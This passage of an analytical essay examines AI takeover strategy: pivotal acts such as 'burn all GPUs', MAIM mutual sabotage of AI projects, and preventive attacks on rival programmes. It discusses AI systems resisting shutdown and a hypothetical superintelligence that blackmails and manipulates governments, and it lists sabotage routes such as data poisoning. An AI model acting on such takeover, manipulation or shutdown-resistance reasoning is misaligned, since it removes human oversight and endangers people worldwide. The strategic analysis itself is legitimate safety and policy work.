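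A country with such an advantage may also decline to use it. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the United States did not attack, and its post-war plan for international control collapsed when Stalin saw that America and its allies could outvote him. The article reports Bostrom's view that much of what restrains humans in this position would not restrain an AI, such as their reluctance to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. A pivotal act would require human leaders to overcome that reluctance at the right moment.

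Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, shifted the focus from dominating the world to preventing one kind of disaster. On Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects, he defined a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. He deliberately kept the definition narrow so that nobody could call a project pivotal just because it might help a little. For example, raising the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal. A pivotal act did not have to involve force. In one of his examples, an AI copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal, so they can do centuries of alignment work while only weeks pass for their rivals.

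The term came into wide use only after 2020. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* notes that most people seem to have learned it from context without reading the definition, and warns that they will be tempted to stretch its meaning.

The best-known statement of the idea is in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Its example is "burn all GPUs", the chips developers use to train AI. Yudkowsky says he does not advocate this. He uses it in place of an act he leaves unnamed because every pivotal act he knows of is politically unacceptable, and he says it would take slightly more power than such an act would need. The example is mainly a test of proposals for aligning AI. He asks whether a proposal could align a system powerful enough to do something on that scale, and he thinks most could not.

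### The argument for acting alone

Yudkowsky wrote a list of obstacles and not a formal case for a pivotal act, but the reasoning there and in the debate that followed rests on three premises:

1. Soon after one group can build AI that could destroy the world, others will be able to build it too, and at least one of them will do so carelessly.
2. Persuasion and regulation will not stop them in time.
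3. It is easier to align an AI for one limited task than to give it a full set of human values.

If these claims are true, the first group to build such an AI should use it on a limited task that stops the other groups. The argument also depends on there being a task large enough to protect the world and small enough for people to trust an AI with it.

### How close behind the rivals would be

Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading actor gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it. Weaker and weaker actors would then gain it as computing got cheaper and algorithms improved. The general claim is plausible, and the delay may be even shorter than he guessed, since Scher and colleagues estimate a gap of six months between American and Chinese companies.

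But a small gap also makes the act harder. A rival six months behind would have AI nearly as good as the leader's, and could use it to defend itself or strike back. The leader could overpower everyone else only if six months made an enormous difference. Yudkowsky expects such sudden jumps in capability, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about small leads apply to anyone who doesn't expect them.

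Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was already sceptical in Grace's reading group. Grace suggested in her notes that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even then it would have only a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A project that began with $100 billion would need a hundredth of the increase to reach the same size. He also thought that a company with an economic lead was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize everyone else's. He accepted that a very fast change could give one actor a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

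The speed of AI progress therefore affects both how badly the world needs a pivotal act and whether anyone could perform one. If progress is very fast, one group might briefly have the power to act, and governments would have little time to try anything else. If progress is slower, no group could safely overpower the others, but governments would have more warning and more time to negotiate. The worst case for the plan is an intermediate speed, too fast for governments to agree on a treaty but too slow for any one group to get far enough ahead of its rivals to act.

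### Whether persuasion and regulation are too slow

In 2022 Yudkowsky described large AI companies whose leaders openly disdained talk of safety. His example of a politically acceptable plan was releasing a language model on Twitter to argue about everything in a scientifically literate way. He thought this might be nice to have but would not stop a careless company from destroying the world six months later. He also thought that restraint by every powerful actor would only postpone the danger, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide, which could remove the time limit.

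Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had worked at MIRI, disputed this part of the argument in two posts in 2022. He agreed that AGI could cause extinction, and that some unsafe project probably would cause it if the world let such projects continue. But he denied that the first group with safe AGI must therefore shut the others down itself. He argued that a company would probably develop other surprising abilities well before it had AGI. It could show these to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and they could then help regulate the technology.

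Critch thought humanity should develop a way to disable hardware by force in an emergency, such as when an AGI escapes onto the internet, and that this would be much better than using explosives. He objected to AI developers planning to do it themselves. One reader of his first post described a trade-off between technical and political power. A group with unlimited technical power would need nobody's consent, and a ruler with unlimited political power would need no AI. Any realistic plan needs some of both, and a plan with less of one needs more of the other.

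Events since then support part of each view. Developers' systems alarmed outsiders in 2026, and companies and governments responded, roughly as Critch expected. But the White House accord in September is not legally enforceable, and no binding international limit on training has followed.

It is also hard to know when to give up on persuasion. Someone could reasonably hold that force is acceptable only after consent has failed, but it may not be clear that consent has failed until a dangerous AI exists. A group that waits for proof could then be too late, but acting sooner might mean attacking while an agreement was still possible.

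### Whether a limited task is easier to align

Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways of aligning a powerful AI. The first is to give it exactly the values that humanity would want on reflection, so that it is safe even if nobody can stop it. He considers these values far too complex to get right on the first attempt. The second is to build an AI that does not share all our values but accepts correction and shutdown. Its makers could use it for a single job without having to settle what a good future looks like.

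He considers the second approach less hopeless than the first, but still fatal with present methods. Resisting shutdown helps an AI pursue almost any goal, so accepting it goes against the way a capable planner reasons. *AGI Ruin* reports that MIRI tried and failed to describe mathematically an agent that would let itself be shut down without actively trying to cause the shutdown.

The limits on the task may also protect people less than they seem to. Yudkowsky argues that there are no weak pivotal acts, because people could probably already do any task simple enough for a harmless system. A task that would change the world must therefore use abilities that people lack, and those abilities carry over to other tasks, just as the ability to drive red cars carries over to blue ones. In his view, the AI would be able to kill everyone, and safety would depend entirely on its makers having designed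 it not to.

A pivotal act would also be hard to rehearse. Developers usually train a system by letting it fail many times, but no group could make a thousand attempts to burn the world's GPUs without being noticed. The group would have to train the AI in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carried over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky concludes that people could not check the plan in advance either, because an AI whose plans they fully understood would be too weak to save the world.

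Christiano disputed this in a public reply to Yudkowsky in June 2022. In his experience of research and engineering, checking a solution is nearly always much easier than finding one, so humans could use ideas they would not have had themselves. He also rejected the search for one decisive act, arguing that no single act had to be sufficient. Aligned systems could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly, and taking up resources that a dangerous AI might otherwise have used to grow.

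His point about checking is convincing for a mathematical proof or code that people can test. It is less convincing for a claim about how a new and much more powerful system will behave once it no longer needs its makers, because a test might miss a mistake that could be fatal. His wider objection doesn't depend on that point. If many modest uses of AI each reduce the danger, developers can avoid the powerful, hard-to-check systems that a pivotal act needs.

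Even if a limited task is easier to carry out safely, attempting it can still be extremely risky. Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI that performed a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought that anyone who got that far could probably reduce the chance below 5% with slightly more effort. Accepting a risk close to 50% makes sense to someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain otherwise, but it would make things far worse for someone who puts the danger from AI at 10%, as Ord does.

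### What the plan does before anyone acts

Much of Critch's case concerns the years a group would spend preparing for an act it may never perform. The group would have to recruit people willing to take a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions would notice and stop cooperating. As the group grew, its members would know each other less well, and anyone who questioned the plan might look like a traitor. If the group did get a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to use the AI quickly, before competitors could defend themselves, and might act rashly.

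The danger could also come from the developer's own staff. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), the second of the two posts, discusses a chief executive who employs people willing to invade other companies' property for the greater good. Those employees might decide that their own boss was the danger and leave with a copy of the AI. Rival developers would fear that the attack might go wrong and kill them or destroy the world, and would hurry to be first with a pivotal act of their own. Critch was relieved that no leading developer seemed to be planning one in 2022.

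*Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics* uses a simple game to show how a pivotal act could encourage racing. Two equally capable developers each choose whether to pursue AI aggressively. A catastrophe is worth −1 to both, and the situation before anyone builds the AI is worth 0. Suppose also, using numbers invented here for illustration, that winning safely is worth 1, a rival's safe success is worth 0, and building the AI carries a 60% chance of catastrophe. If the winner can immediately stop everyone else, the world runs this risk only once. Otherwise, two developers who race each run it, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 84%.

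| A developer's choice | Expected payoff if the rival holds back | Expected payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Race, when the winner can stop everyone else | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Hold back, when the winner can stop everyone else | 0 | −0.6 |
| Race, when the winner cannot stop anyone | −0.2 | −0.76 |
| Hold back, when the winner cannot stop anyone | 0 | −0.6 |

Each developer does best to hold back, whatever the other does, if the winner of the race cannot stop anyone else. But if the winner could carry out a pivotal act, a developer that expects its rival to race should race too. The rival will run the risk anyway, so joining adds no danger and gives the developer an even chance of winning. The possibility of a pivotal act therefore turns a situation where neither would race into a trust dilemma. It lowers the chance of catastrophe when both race, from 84% to 60%, but it also makes them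 more likely to race.

The model leaves out much of what Critch fears, such as hasty work and the chance that the act fails. It also assumes that everyone believes the winner could and would stop the others. A plan that rivals thought unrealistic would not frighten them, so this particular harm should grow as the plan becomes more realistic.

### Spreading the change over many actors

Critch still thinks humanity may need to change course sharply. He separates the result, which he calls a pivotal outcome, from the way of reaching it. In a pivotal process, many states and companies each carry out part of the change, so no single institution transforms the world. He expects this to be safer, because the change comes in pieces, and easier in some ways, because it does not keep alarming everyone else. He admits that it poses very difficult coordination problems and does not promise that humanity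 will solve them.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a worldwide network of devices can physically shut down equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the network would be enough to make the world safe. Building it would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if some countries and companies designed the devices and others agreed to install them.

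Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked how the network would monitor every computer, what would happen to countries that refused, who would control the enforcers, and whether they would stay friendly to the people they ruled. He wrote that he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are. Other readers warned that a very capable AI might be able to hack software complex enough to recognise rogue AI, and that a false alarm could lead to an attack on innocent people's equipment, possibly in China or Russia.

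These are fair questions, but most of them apply at least as strongly to a pivotal act. One group acting alone would face the same countries, with the same computers, without having asked for their consent. Yudkowsky's reply is good evidence that Critch had not yet described a workable process, but it does not show that acting alone would be less frightening.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to making pivotal acts unmentionable. If it turned out that only a pivotal act could save humanity, a community that had refused to discuss the subject would have to improvise one at the last minute. He also argued that a cautious AI project that gives up on pivotal acts becomes less dangerous itself without necessarily making the world safer. He compared this to the American drug regulator's restrictions on Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, which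 reduced the harm from faulty tests but did much more harm by causing a shortage. Bensinger expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones anyway, and feared that extra steps would leave them even less time for alignment.

Another participant in the exchange thought that acts planned in advance as pivotal had perhaps a 2% to 5% chance of being the solution, and wanted more attention to undramatic measures that most of the world could accept. This view reflected a disagreement about how change happens. People who expect AI to develop through sudden breaks tend to look for one decisive move, while those who expect smoother progress see value in many small ones. Bensinger answered that the question was whether a particular act was necessary, and that nobody could settle this by appealing to a general preference for smooth or sudden change.

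Part of the dispute is about terminology. A commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* would drop the term because it encourages people to think up heroic actions, which seldom make complex systems safer. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, answers a similar complaint by pointing out that any series of steps can count as one act if somebody names it. He would count the creation of a powerful global institution that effectively regulates AI, so a treaty could also be a pivotal act under his definition. The important disagreement is whether one actor should impose the change or many should consent to it.

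### What must follow the act

Destroying every AI chip once would not be enough, because people would make more. A reader of Mayer's post pointed out that the AI would have to keep destroying them, and that it would face furious owners and governments trying to stop it. Governments would have to accept this, or the AI would have to resist them. Many military systems also use these chips, so destroying them in another country could start a war. Somebody would also eventually have to be able to switch the AI off, or humanity would permanently lose the benefits of safe AI.

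Mayer concludes that preventing misaligned AGI requires a great deal of lasting control over the world, whether by an AI, a person or a regulator. He allows one fanciful exception, an article that explains alignment so well that nobody who read it could build a misaligned AGI by accident. The control would then be spread across the minds of its readers. Even a pivotal act that begins gently, such as copying a person into a computer and running the copy a million times faster, would have to end with somebody able to stop everyone else.

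A pivotal act is therefore a quick way into strict global control, but the world would still have to live under that control. In the earlier calculation, it shortens the transition, d, but does not by itself lower μ, the yearly danger under control. It may well raise μ, since the controller would have taken power without anyone's consent and before anyone had time to design limits on it. Bostrom argued in 2005 that when one state turns bad, its people can leave and its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, but a bad singleton would have no neighbours and might last for ever.

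Otto Barten, who runs a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, argues in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023) that aligning one powerful AI would not make the world safe, because somebody else could still build an unaligned one. A pivotal act would prevent this, but the leading developers did not appear to be planning one. Without one, an aligned AGI might create a great deal of wealth but not reduce the risk of extinction. The world would still need to regulate hardware or data to keep unsafe actors away from advanced AI.

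Barten then argues that if governments can deny advanced AI to almost everyone, they can use the same powers to deny it to everyone, including the leading developers. If they can keep doing so, they have removed the danger without solving alignment. He would still let companies build AGI once they had shown that it was safe.

This is a good reason not to treat alignment as a substitute for control, but the last step is harder than Barten suggests. Leading developers may support rules that restrict everyone else, and could help enforce them. But if the rules also stopped the leaders, the richest and most capable companies, and perhaps their governments, would become opponents instead of allies.

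A reader disputed the claim that aligned AI could not protect the world from later systems, arguing that it could build so much industry, including in space, that no newcomer could match its resources. The reader added that it could also find and fix weaknesses in computer systems and build physical defences against biological weapons. Barten replied that an AI aligned with human wishes could not expand like this until people were ready, and that most people would find it terrifying. He also doubted that an AI able to take over the world would necessarily be able to build industry in space. The reader accepted that such growth could let one country disarm its rivals. Unless governments trusted each other's promises to hold back, they would then have to choose between expanding fast and falling behind. If so, defence by aligned AI would not avoid the transition to global control, because the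 country that built the defences would become strong enough to impose it.

### A demonstration in place of force

Some proposals would use a powerful AI to change people's minds and then switch it off. In the discussion of Mayer's post, one reader imagined a partly aligned superintelligence that tells its makers that it is not well aligned and that building it was a reckless gamble. It persuades the major governments to ban further AI research, gives them clear evidence that it could have done far worse, and shuts itself down. Governments would enforce the ban, and nobody would lose any hardware.

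The version described is far from harmless, because the AI blackmails and manipulates governments to get the ban. It also has to be powerful enough to do so and still obey its own decision to stop. Mayer preferred a more modest version, in which an AI produces rigorous mathematical arguments or repeatable experiments that show how alignment fails. Mistakes would matter less here, because people would only have been too cautious if half of the dangers turned out to be imaginary, whereas a mistaken proof of safety could kill them. He still listed several problems. An AI capable of this work might already be dangerous, its findings might help others build more capable systems, and it might leave out the dangers it hoped to exploit.

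A demonstration also has to produce the right reaction. The same reader had suggested that a failed takeover by an AI might lead the major powers to ban further development, while stressing that nobody should try to cause one. Mayer put the chance of such a ban at probably less than 10%. Governments that saw an AI nearly take over might decide that their rivals were rushing and that they could develop AI better themselves. A public demonstration could therefore start a race rather than end one, especially if it convinced governments that AI was powerful before it convinced them that nobody could control it.

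### How MIRI came to favour an agreement

MIRI spent most of its history on the technical research that a safe pivotal act would require. In late 2020 it reported that the main research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed. Yudkowsky still wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that somebody would have to align an AI capable of a pivotal act, but he did not think anyone was on course to do it.

MIRI explained its change of strategy in a January 2024 update. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent extinction. But the release of ChatGPT had made officials and the public much more willing to discuss the danger, and government action now looked more likely. So during 2023 MIRI's top priority became raising the chance that the major governments would agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Research came third, after policy and public communication.

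MIRI thus still believed that others would soon be able to build dangerous AI. It became more hopeful about politics, though not very hopeful, and less hopeful that anyone could make an AI safe enough for even one great task. An agreement does not require such an AI. It also closely matches the exception Yudkowsky made in 2022, when he wrote that restraint could work if both hardware and software stopped advancing everywhere. For this reason, the 2025 draft agreement restricts both chips and research.

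The new plan would still give somebody the power to shut down projects in countries that object, so the questions that Yudkowsky put to Critch still apply. Some of them are easier to answer under this plan, since states would negotiate the rules beforehand and share the enforcement. But the plan also brings back the long transition that a pivotal act would have skipped, and during the talks any state that fears losing the race can still threaten or attack its rivals' projects.

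## Threats, sabotage and preventive attack

A country falling behind in the race to build ASI can try to stop the leader instead of catching up. A preventive attack uses force or sabotage now to keep a rival from becoming stronger later. The attacker only has to expect that its position will soon be much worse and that no promise from the rival can change this. It need not think that the rival is about to strike.

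### Why a promise of restraint may not be enough

War does great harm to both sides, so two rational governments should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that one reason they sometimes fail is the commitment problem. A rising state can promise to treat its rival generously in the future, but once it is stronger, nothing stops it from demanding more. The declining state knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

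Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the danger comes from shifts in power that are both large and fast. No peaceful bargain can hold if the increase in what the rising state could secure by fighting is greater than everything the two sides would save by avoiding war. If the shift happens almost at once and the winner of a war takes everything, the condition is

w₂ − w₁ > c₁ + c₂

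Here w₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war now, w₂ is its chance after the shift, and c₁ and c₂ are the damage that war would do to each side, as a share of what is at stake.

Suppose the stakes are worth 100, each side would lose 15 by fighting, whoever wins, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 40% to 80%. The declining state can expect 60 − 15 = 45 if it attacks now. If it waits, its rival will be able to get 80 − 15 = 65 by fighting and won't accept less, which leaves the declining state at most 35. The declining state attacks because the shift of 40 points is larger than the 30 that the two sides together would lose by fighting.

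A slower shift leaves more room for a deal, because the rising state can hand over benefits while it is still weak. The table uses invented numbers, in which each year accounts for 5% of the value of everything still to come and the rising state gives up all of those benefits until the shift is complete.

| Shift in the rising state's chance of winning | Value of attacking now | Most the declining state can get by waiting |
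|---|---|---|
| 40% to 80% in one year | 45 | 38 |
| 40% to 80% over four years, ten points a year | 45 | 47 |
| 40% to 60% in one year | 45 | 57 |
| 40% to certain victory at no cost, in one year | 45 | 5 |
| The same, but a war now would cost the attacker 60 | 0 | 5 |

When the shift takes four years, peace becomes possible, but only if the rising state gives up nearly everything in the meantime. The last two cases are closest to the usual fears about ASI. If ASI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, the loser can expect almost nothing, so even a very destructive war now may look better than waiting. Waiting becomes the better choice only if war would be more destructive still, for example because it would bring nuclear retaliation. Much of the debate about preventive attack therefore depends on how complete a victory ASI would bring and whether anyone could stop an ASI project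 without risking nuclear war.

The calculation also assumes that both governments make the same estimates, which is unlikely with AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike missiles and aircraft, is not easy to count, and that tests of what it can do are often wrong. They add that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

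Fear that a rival will lose control of its AI adds a motive for preventive attack that the standard theory lacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible if a rival cannot credibly promise not to use AGI for domination. But even a credible promise would not reassure a government that expects the rival to lose control of the AI. To remove that fear, the rival would have to stop or slow the project.

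### How mutual sabotage is meant to work

The best-known proposal for managing this danger is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) models MAIM on nuclear mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data.

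The main trigger would be an attempt at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. Rivals would feel threatened because the AI's makers could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it, in which case it might kill everyone.

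A response could start with little violence and become more severe:

1. Spies collect information on a rival's project by hacking its staff's phones and messages or watching its buildings.
2. Saboteurs act secretly. They might corrupt training data, damage a model's weights or make chips fail more often, so that a training run produces a disappointing model.
3. Hackers act openly, deleting code or attacking a data centre's cooling or power supply.
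4. Armed forces strike data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. The conflict widens to attacks on many data centres, or to threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because cyberattacks would be enough. They also think a state could not easily protect its project. No defence can now reliably stop hypersonic missiles from hitting data centres above ground. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction or recruit an insider. They conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, even without a treaty.

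*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a standoff based on threats of sabotage is unlikely to stay peaceful without effort. It recommends that governments make the order of escalation clear to each other, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would also develop more ways of sabotaging AI with software, so that they do not need missiles, and build large data centres far from cities in case someone uses missiles anyway. They would keep chips away from terrorists and rogue states, which threats might not deter. They could also agree not to build fortified data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each remained open to retaliation.

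MAIM could lead to strict global control through inspections. A state that can sabotage its rivals can use that threat to demand access to their data centres, and the rivals have reason to grant it if inspectors can establish that a facility only runs ordinary services. AI systems might eventually carry out some inspections, checking code on the spot and reporting only whether the facility is making a dangerous new model. States could also build joint off-switches. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the stand-off to last for decades. They hope that growing wealth and better relations will eventually let governments develop superintelligence together, slowly and with very little risk.

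They deny advocating attacks. They say they are describing a danger that already exists and suggesting ways to make the situation more stable, much as analysts of nuclear deterrence did in the Cold War. This is a fair reply to the charge that they want a war. But some of their advice would also make attacks easier, especially the advice to acquire more ways of sabotaging AI projects, and a rival may not see the difference between preparing to deter and preparing to attack.

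The comparison with nuclear weapons is also imperfect. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation so terrible that nobody expects to gain by attacking. Under MAIM, a developer would usually lose only its project. Suppose ASI is worth 100 to a state and an attempt to build it costs 5. The attempt is worth making unless the state expects sabotage to work more than 95% of the time. If rivals also threatened to do damage worth 20 to something else whenever they stopped the project, sabotage would have to work only about 79% of the time. The less reliable sabotage is, the more severe the additional harm rivals must threaten, which governments would like to avoid.

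### Whether rivals could see the trigger

A deterrent threat needs a red line that both sides understand. Barnett and Scher, drawing on an analysis of MAIM by their MIRI colleague David Abecassis, add that rivals must be able to see when someone crosses the line, be able and willing to respond, and threaten a response severe enough to change the other side's behaviour. In 2025 they had considerable doubts about whether deterrence over AI would meet these conditions.

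"An aggressive bid for dominance" is a poor red line because it depends on intentions. A limit on a model's capabilities, such as its hacking skill, would be clearer, but rivals would need access to the model to test them. An intelligence recursion is more specific, but it may have no clear starting date. Rendall and colleagues say its early stages are arguably already visible, because AI coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering. If so, companies are approaching the line gradually, and each step may seem too small to justify a confrontation.

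How much rivals can see also depends on how developers build dangerous systems. A large training run needs many thousands of chips, which are hard to hide and fairly easy to disrupt. But Barnett and Scher warn that a small amount of additional training might give an existing model a dangerous ability, and that rivals could then get very little warning. Rivals would get even less warning if developers worked in secret facilities.

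MAIM also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but open enough for rival governments to spy on them. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this. They advise American companies to defend themselves against well-funded terrorist groups, but argue that keeping out the most capable governments would take years and drive away foreign researchers. Even so, a developer has strong commercial reasons to keep rivals out of its systems, and might unintentionally make a strike more likely by improving its security against ordinary thieves.

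More observers do not necessarily make the system safer. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect sabotage if *any* rival considers its project too dangerous, so the most anxious government effectively sets the limit for everyone. In an invented example, if five governments each had an independent 5% chance per year of wrongly deciding that a harmless project had crossed the line, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 23%. Shared inspections could reduce false alarms, but the governments would first have to agree to them.

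### Whether sabotage would buy enough time

Sabotage has to happen within the "breakout time", Barnett and Scher's term for how long a state would need to advance secretly from permitted AI to dangerous AI. Governments could lengthen this time by dismantling data centres and chip factories, as navies scrapped ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But if AI systems could already automate AI research, breakout might be quick even with few chips, and governments might have to delete those systems and return to weaker ones. It would be hard to verify that nobody had kept a copy.

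Some forms of sabotage delay a project more than others. Deleting code does little if the developer has backups, and a ruined training run can restart from an earlier saved version. Destroying chips is more serious because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Stealing a model's weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues list as a covert attack, does not slow the model's owner, and it may help the thief catch up, which would leave two advanced projects instead of one.

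A short delay might still satisfy a state that only wants to avoid falling behind. A six-month delay, for example, would have removed roughly the whole American lead of late 2025. But a short delay would not satisfy a state that fears losing control of AI, because both countries would go on developing it. Barnett and Scher point out that the two governments might rush to build ASI for economic reasons even if they credibly promised not to dominate each other.

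Sabotage therefore has to be repeatable, but each attack reveals a weakness that the victim can then repair. Barnett and Scher ask whether saboteurs might eventually run out of usable methods, which would make deterrence unstable in the long run. They also worry that governments may not develop such methods in time. Even if sabotage kept succeeding at a steady rate, it would leave a large risk over time. If saboteurs have a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, and developers make ten attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 65%.

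Analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks could do enough. Hendrycks and colleagues are confident that they could, while Rendall and colleagues call it unclear. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, who are associated with RAND, examine the question in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), a commentary on the MAIM proposal. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are sceptical in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (Delaney, December 2025) reviews the writing on the subject.

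The case for sabotage is strongest while frontier training still needs huge, visible clusters of chips that nobody can replace quickly. Better algorithms weaken that case, and they also threaten a treaty based on limits to computing power, so MAIM is no substitute for solving that problem. At best it might hold rivals back for a few years while they negotiate.

### Whether sabotage would lead to war

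The two countries with the most advanced AI both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. They cite Wildeford and Delaney's essay and a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Leaders have never seen a superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. This would make them less likely to attack, but also less likely to take seriously the danger of losing control.

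These reasons for calm may not last. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet nuclear missiles close to its coast. Rendall and colleagues think leaders might take a similar risk to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were clearly undergoing a rapid intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its own territory. An AI race could turn a crisis over the island into a war.

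Secretly sabotaging an AI project can avoid a crisis or strengthen deterrence, but it is hard to do both. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, and Hendrycks and colleagues observe that this would give saboteurs cover. But deterrence requires the other side to know that it has been attacked, or at least that it would be. If engineers blame a ruined training run on a software fault, they will fix the fault and try again. If the saboteur makes its responsibility clear enough to send a warning, the victim's government may feel obliged to respond.

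During a crisis, officials might also mistake a break-in by a rival company's AI agents, like those of 2026, for the start of a government sabotage campaign. Direct communication lines between governments would help, as would evidence that a planned attack was aimed only at data centres. Barnett and Scher suggest studying both. They also want responses to escalate in small steps, with clear ways to de-escalate.

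Escalating in small steps can keep a government from going straight to missile strikes, but it can also lead there gradually. If espionage fails to slow a project, a worried government will try covert sabotage, and if that fails too, it will be under pressure to attack openly before the project finishes. The developer will expect worse attacks later and may hurry to finish first. Barnett and Scher note that much of the historical sabotage they know of took place in wartime, which gives little guidance on whether two nuclear powers could sustain a long sabotage campaign in peacetime without open fighting.

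### What happened when states attacked nuclear programmes

Governments have faced a similar choice when rivals tried to build nuclear weapons, and they have considered attacks more often than they have carried them out. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, suggested preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

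In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear programmes of countries without nuclear weapons. They found that both were more likely when the two countries had fought before, when the country developing the weapons was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign-policy interests. This suggests that a government's view of its rival matters as well as the rival's technology. An American government that saw China as an aggressive dictatorship might be alarmed by a Chinese AI project that it would tolerate in Britain. But the study provides little evidence of how willing states are to attack a country that already has nuclear weapons, which is the important case for AI.

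Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981 is the classic example of a preventive strike. It destroyed the reactor before it began operating. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that Iraq had not yet committed itself to a full weapons programme. After the attack, Iraq committed itself to a secret programme based mainly on enriching uranium, which did not require a large, visible reactor. Foreign governments discovered its scale only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991.

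The attack probably removed one route to a bomb, and Iraq never built one. Nobody can know what Iraq would have done with the reactor. But the attack also gave Iraq's leaders more reason to want a bomb and to hide their work. An attack on a large data centre could similarly lead a government that had left AI mostly to private companies to start a secret military project.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly created, more closely resembles the sabotage in MAIM. It destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while showing their operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 machines at its Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The attack did not start a war, which supports the view that covert sabotage can remain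 limited. But it delayed Iran only briefly, and once security researchers discovered the worm, Iran could look for others like it. The attackers also spent years preparing for one target that changed slowly, whereas AI developers change their software and hardware all the time.

In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear sites, and nine days later the United States attacked sites including the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. In a leaked early assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is most of the way to weapons grade. In the following months, the International Atomic Energy Agency could not verify where the uranium was, because Iran had suspended cooperation with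 the agency's inspectors.

The strikes show that a state will attack a heavily protected site if it is worried enough, which gives some support to Hendrycks and colleagues' view that burying a data centre would not make it safe. They also show that an attack can destroy buildings while leaving the attacker less sure of what remains. A missing stock of uranium is like a copied set of model weights in this way, but the weights would be much easier to hide, and anyone with enough chips could use them at once.

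Iraq was an earlier example of this loss of information. After the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors spent years finding and destroying Iraq's prohibited weapons. In December 1998, after Iraq obstructed their work, the United States and Britain bombed it for four days in Operation Desert Fox. The inspectors left just before the bombing, and Iraq did not let any back in until 2002.

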